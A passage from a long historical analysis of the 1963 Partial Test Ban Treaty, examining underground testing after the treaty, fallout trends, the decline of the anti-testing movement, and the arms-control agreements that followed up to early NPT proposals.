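| 1988 | 0 | 15 | 0.3 | 0 | 16 |
| 1989 | 0 | 11 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 |
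| 1990 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1991 | 0 | 7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1992 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The four open-air American tests in 1963 were experiments on how an accident would scatter nuclear material. The last American weapon test in the atmosphere was on 4 November 1962. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, gives Soviet yields only as totals, with 247 megatons in the atmosphere and 38 underground.

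From 1964 to 1992, the United States conducted 683 underground tests and the Soviet Union 494. These 1,177 tests were two-thirds of all the tests the two countries ever conducted, so the treaty did not stop testing.

Testing also became easier to hide. In December 1993, the US government disclosed 204 tests that it had never announced, all conducted in 1963 or later according to Norris and Cochran's annual count. Outsiders had already detected 111 of them, mostly by seismic monitoring.

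Burr and Montford write that the treaty helped both sides develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event." This is a good description of the Soviet Union, which had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty but conducted nine in 1964 and 31 a year by the late 1970s. It fits the United States less well, because the Americans had already moved most of their testing underground before the treaty required it. They conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any year after the treaty.

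### Did the United States test more after the treaty?

The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, as Boyer writes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists 183 tests from 1958 to 1962 and 229 from 1964 to 1968, excluding joint tests with Britain.

The comparison is still misleading because the earlier period includes the entire moratorium. The United States averaged about seven tests a month during the roughly 25 months of that period when it was testing, and just under four a month after the treaty.

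The decline is larger when measured against 1962 alone. The United States conducted 96 tests that year and averaged 46 a year from 1964 to 1968. But 1962 was not a normal year either, since Norris and Cochran attribute its high number of tests to the expectation of a ban. The years 1955 to 1957 are probably a better guide to ordinary testing, because they came before both the moratorium and the rush to test ahead of a ban. They averaged 23 tests a year, half the rate of 1964 to 1968.

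Boyer's comparison also leaves out the size of the explosions and the Soviet side.

| | 1958–1962 | 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | 183 | 229 |
| American tests underground | 82 | 229 |
| Estimated yield of American tests | 59.8 megatons | 10.1 megatons |
| Soviet tests | 172 | 75 |
| Soviet tests underground | 2 | 75 |

The total yield of American tests fell by five-sixths, and the average yield fell from about 320 kilotons to about 44. The number of Soviet tests fell by more than half, although the earlier period included the same moratorium. Underground tests almost completely replaced atmospheric ones in the United States, but in the Soviet Union the replacement was slow and partial. The Soviet Union did not reach 31 tests a year until the late 1970s, and it never came near its 1962 total of 79.

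### What designers could do underground

A test in a vertical shaft took about a year to prepare. Crews drilled a hole three to twelve feet wide, usually 600 to 1,000 feet deep for a device of less than 20 kilotons and 1,500 to 2,200 feet deep for one of 20 to 150 kilotons. They placed the device at the lower end of a canister up to 250 feet long, packed the canister with instruments, and lowered it into the hole. Then they filled the hole with layers of gravel and sand and with epoxy plugs to keep the gases in.

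When the device exploded, the instruments sent their readings up the cables in a fraction of a millisecond, before the explosion destroyed the instruments. A few days later, a crew drilled down to collect debris samples, which chemists could use to work out the yield and how much of the nuclear fuel had burned. Designers could therefore learn whether the device had worked as intended, which was the main thing they wanted to know.

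According to Norris and Cochran, between 75 and 80 percent of American tests each year served to develop a particular new warhead. A modern design typically took about six tests, though the warhead for the MX, a large land-based missile, took ten. Twenty new or significantly modified types of warhead entered the American stockpile between 1970 and 1993. Very few tests dealt with existing weapons, and only eight of some 300 since 1970 served to correct defects in them.

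The most important of these were probably warheads for missiles that could attack several targets at once. A missile can lift only so much weight, so designers had to make each warhead small and light while keeping its yield high. Boyer notes that a single American missile could eventually carry up to 16 separately aimed warheads. Norris and Cochran think the laboratories probably tested the basic warhead designs for three multiple-warhead missiles (the MX, the submarine-launched Trident II and an improved Minuteman III) at full yield before March 1976, when a 150-kiloton limit took effect.

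The treaty ruled out very large explosions just as American designers were losing interest in them. Designers could still test underground at yields up to several hundred kilotons, the range in which the competition in multiple warheads would take place. The total yield of American tests fell sharply, but designers kept the tests they most needed. The objection that the treaty only moved testing underground is therefore more serious than the test counts suggest.

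MacDonald (2013), in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, argues that an early total ban could have prevented further development of the hydrogen bomb and of warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. The hydrogen bomb is a weak example for a ban in 1963, because the United States had tested one in 1952 and both powers had tested many since. The small warheads are a stronger example. In March 1958, the panel led by Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that small, light American weapons would not have reached their best possible performance by the end of that year, so later tests could still improve them.

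Bethe did not think the remaining improvements were critical. In a private conversation that November, which Burr and Montford summarize, he said the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield." A total ban in 1963 might have left both sides with heavier warheads and fewer of them on each missile, but they would still have had thousands of working weapons and could have kept building more.

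Underground testing also let the laboratories pursue ideas that failed. In the 1980s, they worked on five kinds of weapon that would have turned a nuclear explosion into a beam or a spray of fast pellets, including an X-ray laser for missile defense. A senior physicist at Los Alamos estimated that each might take 100 to 200 tests to perfect. Technical failures and tight budgets forced the government to severely cut back the work.

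### What the ban prevented

No shaft could contain an explosion as large as the 15-megaton Castle Bravo test, let alone the Soviet bomb of at least 50 megatons. The largest American underground test, on Amchitka Island in Alaska in November 1971, yielded about five megatons and required a shaft more than a mile deep. The test's yield was still more than 300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, well above the "fifty times the size" that Boyer mentions for tests in the 1960s.

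Ending very large tests did much to reduce fallout. The United Nations radiation committee, UNSCEAR (2000), in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, counts 543 atmospheric tests by all countries, with a combined yield of 440 megatons. Twenty-five of them, each of about four megatons or more, produced nearly two-thirds of that yield.

The treaty also ended some of the armed forces' experiments. They could no longer fire a missile and explode its warhead at the end of the flight, as the United States had done with a Polaris missile in 1962, or explode a weapon near ships or high above the earth. As a partial substitute, they exposed missile and satellite parts to the radiation from small explosions in tunnels under the Nevada desert. These tests could show whether a component would survive, but they could not reproduce how a high-altitude explosion disrupts radar and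 radio over a large area.

### The fall in fallout

Fallout continued after the tests stopped, as debris came down from the upper atmosphere. Strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere peaked in 1963 and had dropped by roughly nine-tenths by 1967. Carbon-14, which nuclear explosions create from nitrogen in the air, declined more slowly. The tests had nearly doubled the amount in the northern hemisphere's air by 1963–64, and about half of the excess had gone by the early 1970s, mostly into the oceans and plants.

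The treaty was only partly responsible for this. Neither superpower tested a weapon in the atmosphere in 1963, so the pause began months before the signing. The earlier moratorium had broken down, but the treaty made this pause last.

France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, but on a much smaller scale. According to *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, their atmospheric tests, including a few French ones before 1963, came to about 32 megatons, or about 7 percent of the world total.

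Underground tests released radioactive material only infrequently, according to UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The worst American case that Norris and Cochran describe was Baneberry, a Nevada test in December 1970 that released 6.7 million curies into the air. Officials then set up a panel of scientists to review the plans for sealing each test, and it met about 200 times over the next two decades. There were far more underground tests than atmospheric ones, but they exposed people to less radiation, according to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency.

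We can roughly estimate how much fallout the same tests would have caused in the open air. Strontium-90 comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, not from the fusion that supplies much of a hydrogen bomb's energy. UNSCEAR estimates from measurements that 604 petabecquerels of strontium-90 were deposited worldwide (a petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays a second), which corresponds to about 155 megatons of fission.

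American tests from 1964 to 1992 had a total yield of about 38 megatons, and Soviet underground tests had about the same, for a total of about 76 megatons. UNSCEAR assumes that fission supplies about half the yield of tests between 0.5 and 5 megatons and all the yield of tests below 0.1 megatons. On those assumptions, between 38 and 76 megatons of the total came from fission. If the two countries had exploded the same devices high in the air, they would have increased the strontium-90 that all atmospheric tests spread around the world by between a quarter and a half.

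The harm from fallout would have been hard to see in any one person. But Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by two American health agencies, which tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

### An "arms-control disaster"?

Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and an "arms-control disaster" in his 1975 article "The Charade of Piecemeal Arms Limitation." The fallout record supports the first description. For the second, critics can point to more than a thousand underground tests and a new generation of warheads.

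In a 1976 passage that Boyer quotes, Alva Myrdal, a Swedish arms-control specialist, wrote that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had "institutionalized" the superpowers' competition and that nobody could call the result arms limitation. She was discussing limits on missiles, but "institutionalized" also fits the test ban's safeguards, in which the American government promised more weapons development to win approval for the treaty.

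Boyer also mentions a SIPRI researcher who went further, borrowing John Stuart Mill's line that a small remedy for a great evil produces no result at all. That is wrong about the partial ban. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere had released hundreds of megatons in the eighteen years before the treaty, and the three governments that signed it never tested there again.

Defenders of the treaty can reply to Feld that without it the same tests would have continued in the open air. This is persuasive for the Soviet Union, which conducted 78 of its 79 tests in 1962 above ground. It is only partly true of the United States, which had already conducted more than half of its tests that year underground and would probably have continued to do many of them there.

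France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Both faced pressure from an international norm that the treaty had helped create, so they might have continued even longer without the treaty. The superpowers might have stopped sooner than France and China did, because they had more experience of testing underground. Even so, a reasonable guess is that the superpowers would otherwise have continued open-air tests for another ten years, with the Soviet Union conducting most of them.

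Feld's view depends on what would have happened without the treaty. If the real alternative in 1963 had been a total ban, every later underground test would count against the treaty, but Khrushchev and the Senate had not been able to agree on one. A voluntary halt to atmospheric tests was more likely. Both countries would then have been just as free to test underground, and the laboratories could have developed the same warheads. The test counts therefore show that the treaty did little to restrain weapons development, but not that it made matters worse.

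The safeguards are better evidence for the ceiling reading because they resulted directly from ratification. The Joint Chiefs would have pressed for a large test program anyway, and the number of American underground tests never rose above its 1962 level. But without a treaty to ratify, the Chiefs would have had much less leverage, and no president would have had to promise them continued testing.

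## Public concern and the anti-testing movement after 1963

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in return for a promise of more testing. The people who had campaigned against testing got an end to most fallout and a sentence in the preamble about further talks. Within a few years their organizations had shrunk, closed or turned to other causes, and governments went on testing underground with little public opposition. Even if the treaty caused much of this decline, the decline supports the view that the treaty stalled later arms control only if the movement had influenced governments before 1963 and could have gone on to stop underground tests.

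### The movement before the treaty

The campaign grew out of the fallout scares of the mid-1950s. Its most important American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957 with Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, as co-chairman. SANE bought newspaper advertisements, recruited famous sponsors and cultivated sympathetic politicians. One advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a young girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960, thousands came to a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden in New York.

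SANE did not much want help from students, according to Boyer, and students formed their own groups. The Student Peace Union, founded in Chicago in 1959, drew hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. In February 1962, campus groups brought 5,000 students to Washington, where some met members of Congress and others marched. Women Strike for Peace, which started in 1961, quickly organized demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities.

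In 1957, Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, predicted that the tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects, as Foreign Policy In Focus recounts. He gathered thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition against testing and presented it to the United Nations in 1958. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held marches linked to Aldermaston, site of the country's weapons laboratory, that drew up to 150,000 people.

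### Its influence on governments

American officials complained about this pressure at the time. Peace Magazine quotes Secretary of State Dulles on "a popular and diplomatic pressure for limitation of armament that cannot be resisted" without losing the goodwill of allies and many Americans. In 1957, the year before the moratorium began, weapons scientists urged Eisenhower to keep testing, and he replied that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms."

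After meeting Kennedy in November 1962, Cousins also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and he helped write the American University speech that announced the Moscow test ban talks. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling the main credit for pushing the president toward the 1963 treaty.

Most Americans were less worried about testing than the activists were. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) examined 42 national and 18 state polls on testing and a test ban. In April 1954, a month after the Castle Bravo accident, 71 percent of Americans supported going ahead with hydrogen bomb tests. Graham found only one survey between 1945 and 1963 in which a majority opposed American atmospheric tests. But an average of 67 percent supported a ban that also bound the Soviet Union.

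Graham concludes that people were answering two separate questions. They did not want the United States to stop testing alone, but they were happy for both sides to stop together. This may explain part of the apparent swing from support for the moratorium in late 1959 to support for testing in July 1961. Both sides were observing the moratorium, while a question about American tests could sound like a proposal for the United States to stop alone.

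Few people raised testing as a concern on their own. In four national polls in 1959, only 1 to 3 percent named it as the country's most important problem. Interest averaged 34 percent when pollsters asked about it directly or put it on a list. In surveys from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 percent of the public gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a treaty.

The active pressure therefore came from an organized minority at home and from opinion abroad. Graham cites two earlier studies that credit foreign opinion with persuading the State Department to support the moratorium. Governments also had their own reasons. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance that might have led to war between them. The movement was one influence among several, but without it Eisenhower would have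 had less reason to overrule his weapons advisers.

### What the polls show about 1963

Boyer gives the best-known figures for a collapse of public concern. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons, which had surged in 1954, dropped steeply after 1963.

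The two percentages are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. The first dates from four years before the treaty, so the fall could have happened at any time between the two. The date of the second is also uncertain, because the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* puts it in 1964.

Worse, the pollsters may have asked different questions. Boyer's sources for the two figures are a collection of Gallup polls and a book by Albert Cantril and Charles Roll on Americans' hopes and fears. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Cantril (1965)* describes a survey from about 1960 in which interviewers asked people what they feared for their country's future. If the 64 percent came from a question of that kind, it measures how many people feared war, not how many thought it the most urgent problem, since a person can fear war but worry more about jobs or schools.

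Several questions that Gallup repeated give a better picture. The table uses results reprinted in Smith (2003), *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*. It shows the share of Americans who thought a world war was likely within five years, the share of answers that named a foreign affairs issue as the country's most important problem, and the share of Americans who thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible. A dash means Smith gives no figure for that period.

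| Period | World war likely within five years | Foreign affairs among "most important problem" answers | Peaceful settlement possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1959 | 31% | – | 66% |
| September 1961–January 1962 | 53% | 60% | 53% |
| December 1962 | – | 61% | 61% |
| April–June 1963 | 24% | – | 48% |
| August 1963 | – | – | 44% |
| March 1964 | – | 28% | 47% |
| June–July 1965 | 34% | 56% | – |

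Fear of war had already fallen by more than half before Kennedy announced the Moscow talks. In these polls, it peaked in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis and just after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Later that year, 30 percent of Americans told Gallup that fear of nuclear war or fallout had left them with a general sense of dread. By April 1963, only 24 percent expected a world war within five years. That figure rose to 34 percent by June 1965, almost two years after the treaty.

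The treaty also did not persuade more people that the two sides could settle their differences. In a Gallup poll that began in August 1963, ten days after the signing, 44 percent thought a peaceful settlement was possible, down from 61 percent the previous December. The wording had changed slightly, but widespread relief should still have shown up in the results. The newspapers and commentators who greeted the treaty with what one called "euphoria" seem to have been more excited than their readers.

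The treaty could more plausibly have affected the second column. Foreign affairs fell from 61 percent of answers in December 1962, before the treaty, to 28 percent in March 1964, after it. About half of that fall came from answers about Cuba, which dropped from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, with most of the decline by September 1963. The treaty may have contributed to the other half, but so may the growing attention to civil rights. By July 1965 foreign affairs had risen back to 56 percent, about the same as in 1960, but the answers were increasingly about Vietnam.

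### The organizations

Few people had ever ranked testing as their top concern, so the fate of the organized minority is a better measure of political pressure than national polls are. Some of this organized opposition disappeared quickly. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Students for Peace and Disarmament, formed at the University of Wisconsin in 1962 to oppose testing and the arms race, dropped the nuclear issue in the fall of 1963 and organized a rally against American involvement in Vietnam.

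People at the time connected the change with the treaty. In January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long." He blamed the easing of the Cuban conflict, the test ban and signs of better Soviet-American relations. His account is better evidence than most later verdicts because he was watching the audience he had spent years trying to reach. However, he did not try to separate the three causes.

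A manifesto from Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main organization of the new student left, comes closer to showing pressure release. *America and the New Era*, written soon after the treaty was announced, cited the agreement as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war and understood that this required deals with Moscow. According to Boyer, SDS concluded that it should concentrate on American interventions abroad. It thus used the treaty as a reason to leave the nuclear issue to the government. But SDS already had other reasons to move on. Its members disliked SANE's reliance on famous names and its exclusion of communists, admired the civil rights movement, and found that people in poor neighborhoods cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

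Outside the United States, the movement was still growing. Wittner (1998), in *The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, estimates that 200,000 people took part in antinuclear Easter marches in 13 countries in 1962. By 1964 the number had reached half a million, in 20 countries. Average turnout per country also rose, from about 15,000 to 25,000, so the additional countries do not account for all of the growth. If the treaty had satisfied these people, turnout should have fallen at the 1964 marches, about eight months after the signing.

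One likely explanation is that many of the marchers wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not do. Polls in early 1963 found supporters of abolition outnumbering opponents by 9 to 1 in Britain, 21 to 1 in West Germany and 48 to 1 in France. A partial test ban could address concern about fallout much more easily than concern about the weapons themselves. Within a few years, however, the European campaigns had faded too, which *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* attributes to the politics and culture of the late 1960s.

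SANE also remained active after the treaty. At a board meeting in July 1966, "Disarmament-Nuclear Tests-Non-Proliferation" was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. SANE's executive director, Donald Keys, wrote that the group would much rather work on disarmament, but he saw no realistic prospect of progress during the war. Keys and Cousins resigned in 1967 as SANE moved closer to the radical wing of the antiwar movement, and in 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

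### Separating the causes

Vietnam cannot have been the main reason for the first losses, because the major American escalation began in February 1965, when the Student Peace Union had already been gone for most of a year. The war better explains why the activists did not come back. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons were still a political issue that year, as the Senate was debating a missile defense system.

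Relief after the Cuban crisis could explain why polls showed less fear of war by April 1963, but it explains the activity of anti-testing organizations less well. Cousins and SANE were still pressing for a test ban that spring, and marches abroad continued to grow, so people could evidently feel safer and still campaign.

The movement's exhaustion is harder to date. Peace Magazine mentions activists who retreated into private life after a decade of struggle. Some of SANE's trouble began in 1960, when Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harboring communists. SANE responded by barring communists from membership. Several directors, including Pauling, resigned, and its student branch broke away. These quarrels at first produced more activism, because the students who left started new groups, but they also left the movement with little to hold it together once the treaty had met its most popular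 demand.

The treaty itself ended visible fallout, so the end of fallout can't count as a fully separate cause of the decline in public concern. Boyer quotes the psychiatrist Jerome Frank, who observed in 1967 that people scarcely think of missiles because they cannot see, feel, taste or smell them. Parents could worry about strontium-90 in their children's milk, but a test 2,000 feet under Nevada gave a family in Chicago no similar reason to worry about what they drank.

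A voluntary halt to atmospheric tests, the most likely alternative to the treaty, would also have taken mushroom clouds out of the newspapers. The treaty added a signing ceremony, a Senate vote and the impression that governments now had the problem under control. These probably mattered to students looking for the next cause, and the SDS manifesto shows that they mattered to some. An informal halt might have kept activists more alert, because either government could have ended it at any time.

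Boyer also points to slower changes, such as publicity for nuclear power and the growing acceptance of deterrence, the theory that each side's ability to destroy the other would keep both from attacking. These made nuclear weapons seem less alarming later in the decade, but neither changed suddenly in 1963.

On this evidence, the treaty was probably an important cause of the early decline in American campaigning against tests. It was at most a minor cause of the collapse of campaigning abroad, and it did not cause the larger fall in fear of war.

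### The fear of lulling

In 1963 the treaty's opponents also expected it to make the public complacent, but they feared that Americans would stop supporting military strength. Michael Krepon's *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) collects examples of this argument, usually called the lulling hypothesis. Robert Strausz-Hupé, who advocated a harder line against Moscow, told the Senate that the treaty was creating a dangerous belief in a coming détente. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "the fear of a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance."

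The lulling hypothesis and pressure release both begin with a public that relaxes. This could slow either arming or disarmament, depending on which policies need public pressure to continue. Further limits on testing needed it more than the American weapons program did. The program had budgets, laboratories and the Joint Chiefs' safeguards behind it, while further limits had only a few private organizations and a promise in the treaty's preamble.

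The Chiefs' fear proved wrong at least for testing, since the underground program stayed large. Supporters of the lulling hypothesis could say that this was because the safeguards, which were meant to prevent lulling, worked. They would have more trouble explaining the polls, which found Americans less hopeful about a settlement with Moscow in August 1963 than they had been eight months earlier. In 1965, more Americans expected a world war than had before the treaty.

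Henry Kissinger answered the same objection at a White House briefing on the 1972 missile agreements, arguing that the country should not have to keep up tension just to pay for weapons it needed anyway. By the same reasoning, a disarmament campaign would need supporters whose commitment did not depend on fear, and the anti-testing movement had not found enough of them.

### Could the movement have stopped underground tests?

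Even at its strongest, before the treaty made underground testing the only legal option, the movement put little pressure on governments over underground tests. After the moratorium broke down in 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned Kennedy of a "serious political reaction" if the United States resumed testing. That worry delayed American atmospheric tests for months but underground tests for only two weeks. The underground total peaked in 1962, the year students marched on Washington.

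Graham argues that the activists' strategy indirectly helped to bring about a limited ban instead of a total one. The activists campaigned on fallout and asked the United States to stop or suspend its tests, when most Americans would have supported a ban that also bound Moscow. In his view, this hid the strength of that support from politicians. Kennedy learned how popular a two-sided ban was only after deciding to negotiate a limited treaty.

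He is right that a campaign for a verified, two-sided ban would have had a reason to continue after 1963. But he overstates how much the activists' mistake mattered. In late 1959 a large majority supported the moratorium he calls unpopular, and Kennedy was seeking a total ban in any case. People who supported a ban in principle also did not necessarily support a particular number of inspections. In a 1957 Minnesota poll, 80 percent said they could not count on the Soviet Union to keep a test ban agreement. Senators who opposed a treaty with three inspections a year could have appealed to that distrust, and no American campaign could have made Khrushchev accept seven.

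The 1980s provide a partial test of what a large movement could do without radioactive fallout as an issue. Nearly a million people rallied against the arms race in New York in June 1982. According to Peace Magazine, polls showed that 70 to 80 percent of Americans supported the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The treaty had therefore not permanently ended public concern. New missiles and President Reagan's talk of nuclear war revived it, even though tests were still underground and out of public view.

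Yet the United States tested slightly more often from 1982 to 1984 than in the three years before. The same protests had more effect on missiles. They helped persuade the administration to offer to give up a whole class of missiles in Europe, and Congress cut the planned force of large land-based missiles from 200 to 50. Those missiles needed votes in Congress or the consent of allied governments whose citizens were protesting. Underground tests took place on American territory under a long-established program, which gave protesters fewer chances to intervene.

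A movement that stayed strong after 1963 would probably have met the same difficulty. It could have helped most when both governments were already negotiating a total ban, by giving a president some public support against opposition from the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs.

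## The agreements of 1963 to 1968 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The campaign against testing was shrinking in the United States, but the American and Soviet governments kept making agreements. Between 1963 and 1968 they set up a direct line between their capitals, agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, cut their production of bomb material and settled the text of the NPT. These agreements are the main evidence for the stepping-stone reading. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) expressed the usual view that the partial ban "helped pave the way" for the NPT. The dates fit that view, but some of this work had begun before August 1963, and the governments had reasons for it that had little to do with testing.

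### The hotline and the exchange of gestures

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between them for use in a crisis, less than ten days after Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, according to Russia Matters. Negotiators did not initial the partial ban until 25 July, so the hotline cannot have resulted from it. The Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, is a more obvious cause.

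The hotline fits better into a theory about small gestures. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), to produce what he called "an arms race in reverse." One side makes a conciliatory move, announces it publicly and invites the other to respond. The move has to be small enough to reverse without danger but large enough that the adversary can't dismiss it. If the adversary responds in kind, the first side makes a bigger move.

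The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analyzed the events of 1963 in these terms in "The Kennedy Experiment." Kennedy began the exchange by halting atmospheric tests. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Khrushchev ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers. The hotline and the partial ban followed. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, the nuclear policy specialist Matthew Bunn writes that both sides also cut their defense budgets, their frontline troops in Central Europe and their production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs.

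If this account is right, the partial ban was one move in a series that had started without it. In 1964, for example, each government announced its own cut in fissile material production, with no joint treaty and no inspectors, and nothing in the partial ban made this easier. The ban may have improved the mood, but so had the gestures before it. The cuts also required little sacrifice. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, neither side gave up anything in this period that would have closed off its future options.

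Kennedy was probably not deliberately running an experiment. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the June speech.

The exchange slowed in the autumn of 1963, within months of the signing. Etzioni thought this happened because West Germany and other allies were objecting more and more bitterly, an election year was approaching, and officials believed Western hopes for further agreements were too high. Another reason he gave was that Moscow had begun to offer initiatives of its own, which Washington would have had to match to preserve the new mood. Bunn replied that Etzioni overlooked the steps that continued under President Lyndon Johnson, who took office when Kennedy was killed in November.

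The worry about excessive hope looks misplaced, since the polls showed Americans less hopeful about a settlement with Moscow after the signing than the previous December. If Etzioni was right about the motive, the administration held back partly because it worried about optimism that most Americans did not feel.

### Was détente within reach?

Mastny (2008) asks in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of Cold War tensions. The argument that it was starts with Khrushchev's wide political agenda in Moscow, which included the non-aggression pact that Gromyko requested. Burr and Montford write that Harriman and Hailsham gave these subjects only lip service. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, Khrushchev abandoned his five-year demand for a ban on tests in every environment and got "nothing but a temporary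 change of international atmosphere" in return.

On this view, a narrow technical agreement took the place of a political one. The two governments dealt with fallout, which was easy, and left unresolved the division of Germany and the military standoff there. Etzioni had more faith in small steps, but he also thought the thaw ended largely because Western governments did not want to go further.

It is less clear that Kennedy could have gone further. A non-aggression pact would have implied some acceptance of East Germany, which the West German government refused to recognize, and Etzioni mentions West German anger even at the modest steps of 1963. The partial ban also didn't stop anyone from returning to the pact later, but the two leaders ran out of time. Kennedy was dead within four months of the signing, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964.

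The missed-chance argument therefore shows that the partial ban did not by itself lead to a broader settlement, but not that the ban prevented one.

### Weapons in space

The best evidence from before the NPT that the test ban was a stepping stone to later agreements concerns outer space. Between 1959 and 1962, Western governments repeatedly proposed to bar military uses of space. In September 1960, Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply to space the principles of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and weapons tests on the continent. The Soviet Union refused unless the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short-range and medium-range missiles.

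The Soviet position changed after the partial ban was signed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. On 19 September 1963, about six weeks later, Foreign Minister Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and he no longer tied it to bases. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said that the United States did not intend to station such weapons in space. On 17 October, the Assembly unanimously called on all states not to station them there.

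The resolution had no verification provisions. American officials supported it anyway because they thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. They had accepted the partial ban for the same reason.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes further and says the partial ban eased Soviet concerns, which allowed Moscow to accept the later treaty on space. The timing makes some influence likely, since within weeks of the ban Moscow changed a position it had held for years. But by the spring of 1963 the United States had also removed its medium-range missiles from Turkey, as Kennedy had secretly promised in the deal that ended the Cuban crisis. That left Moscow with less to gain from making an agreement on space conditional on the bases. The agreement also didn't require either power to give up a weapon it badly wanted.

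Turning the resolution into a treaty took three more years. According to the State Department's history, the United States pressed for a treaty in 1965 and 1966 to "sustain the momentum for arms control agreements." The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of outer space. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, and the Senate approved it unanimously that April.

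The parties to the Outer Space Treaty promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, and to use the moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not ban other weapons in orbit, so it was partial, like the test ban.

The Outer Space Treaty took little from the partial ban. Its preamble recalls the UN resolution of October 1963 but does not mention the test ban, and the State Department names the Antarctic Treaty as the model. The withdrawal terms also differ, since a party to the Outer Space Treaty gives a year's notice and need not cite extraordinary events. If the partial ban helped produce the treaty, it did so by making Moscow more willing to negotiate.

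### The Irish proposal

The NPT's central bargain was written down well before the partial test ban. Its main author was Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister. Mervyn O'Driscoll's *The Aiken Factor*, published by the Wilson Center, describes Aiken's campaign at the United Nations. Aiken thought that full disarmament might take generations and that halting the spread of nuclear weapons was a realistic first step.

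In October 1958, delegates at the United Nations were preoccupied with tests and fallout, so Aiken attached his idea to a resolution asking governments to suspend testing. Under his proposal, while the suspension lasted, the nuclear powers would not supply nuclear weapons to other countries, and those countries would not develop them. Opposition was so strong that he withdrew the draft and asked only for a vote on a paragraph saying that more nuclear states would endanger peace. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, on 31 October, the day the test ban talks opened in Geneva.

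Most of the abstentions came from Western-aligned countries. Aiken's proposal seemed to threaten NATO's plans to share nuclear weapons among its members, which were meant to reassure allies who doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. Disagreement over nuclear sharing also held up the NPT until 1966.

Aiken returned every year, and the General Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. The Kennedy administration supported a stronger one in 1961, but a cable to the U.S. Department of State (1961) reported in October that most NATO members had firmly refused to support it despite a strong American appeal. Irish diplomats worded the text to avoid the subject of NATO nuclear sharing and got it adopted in December by acclamation, which also got around French objections.

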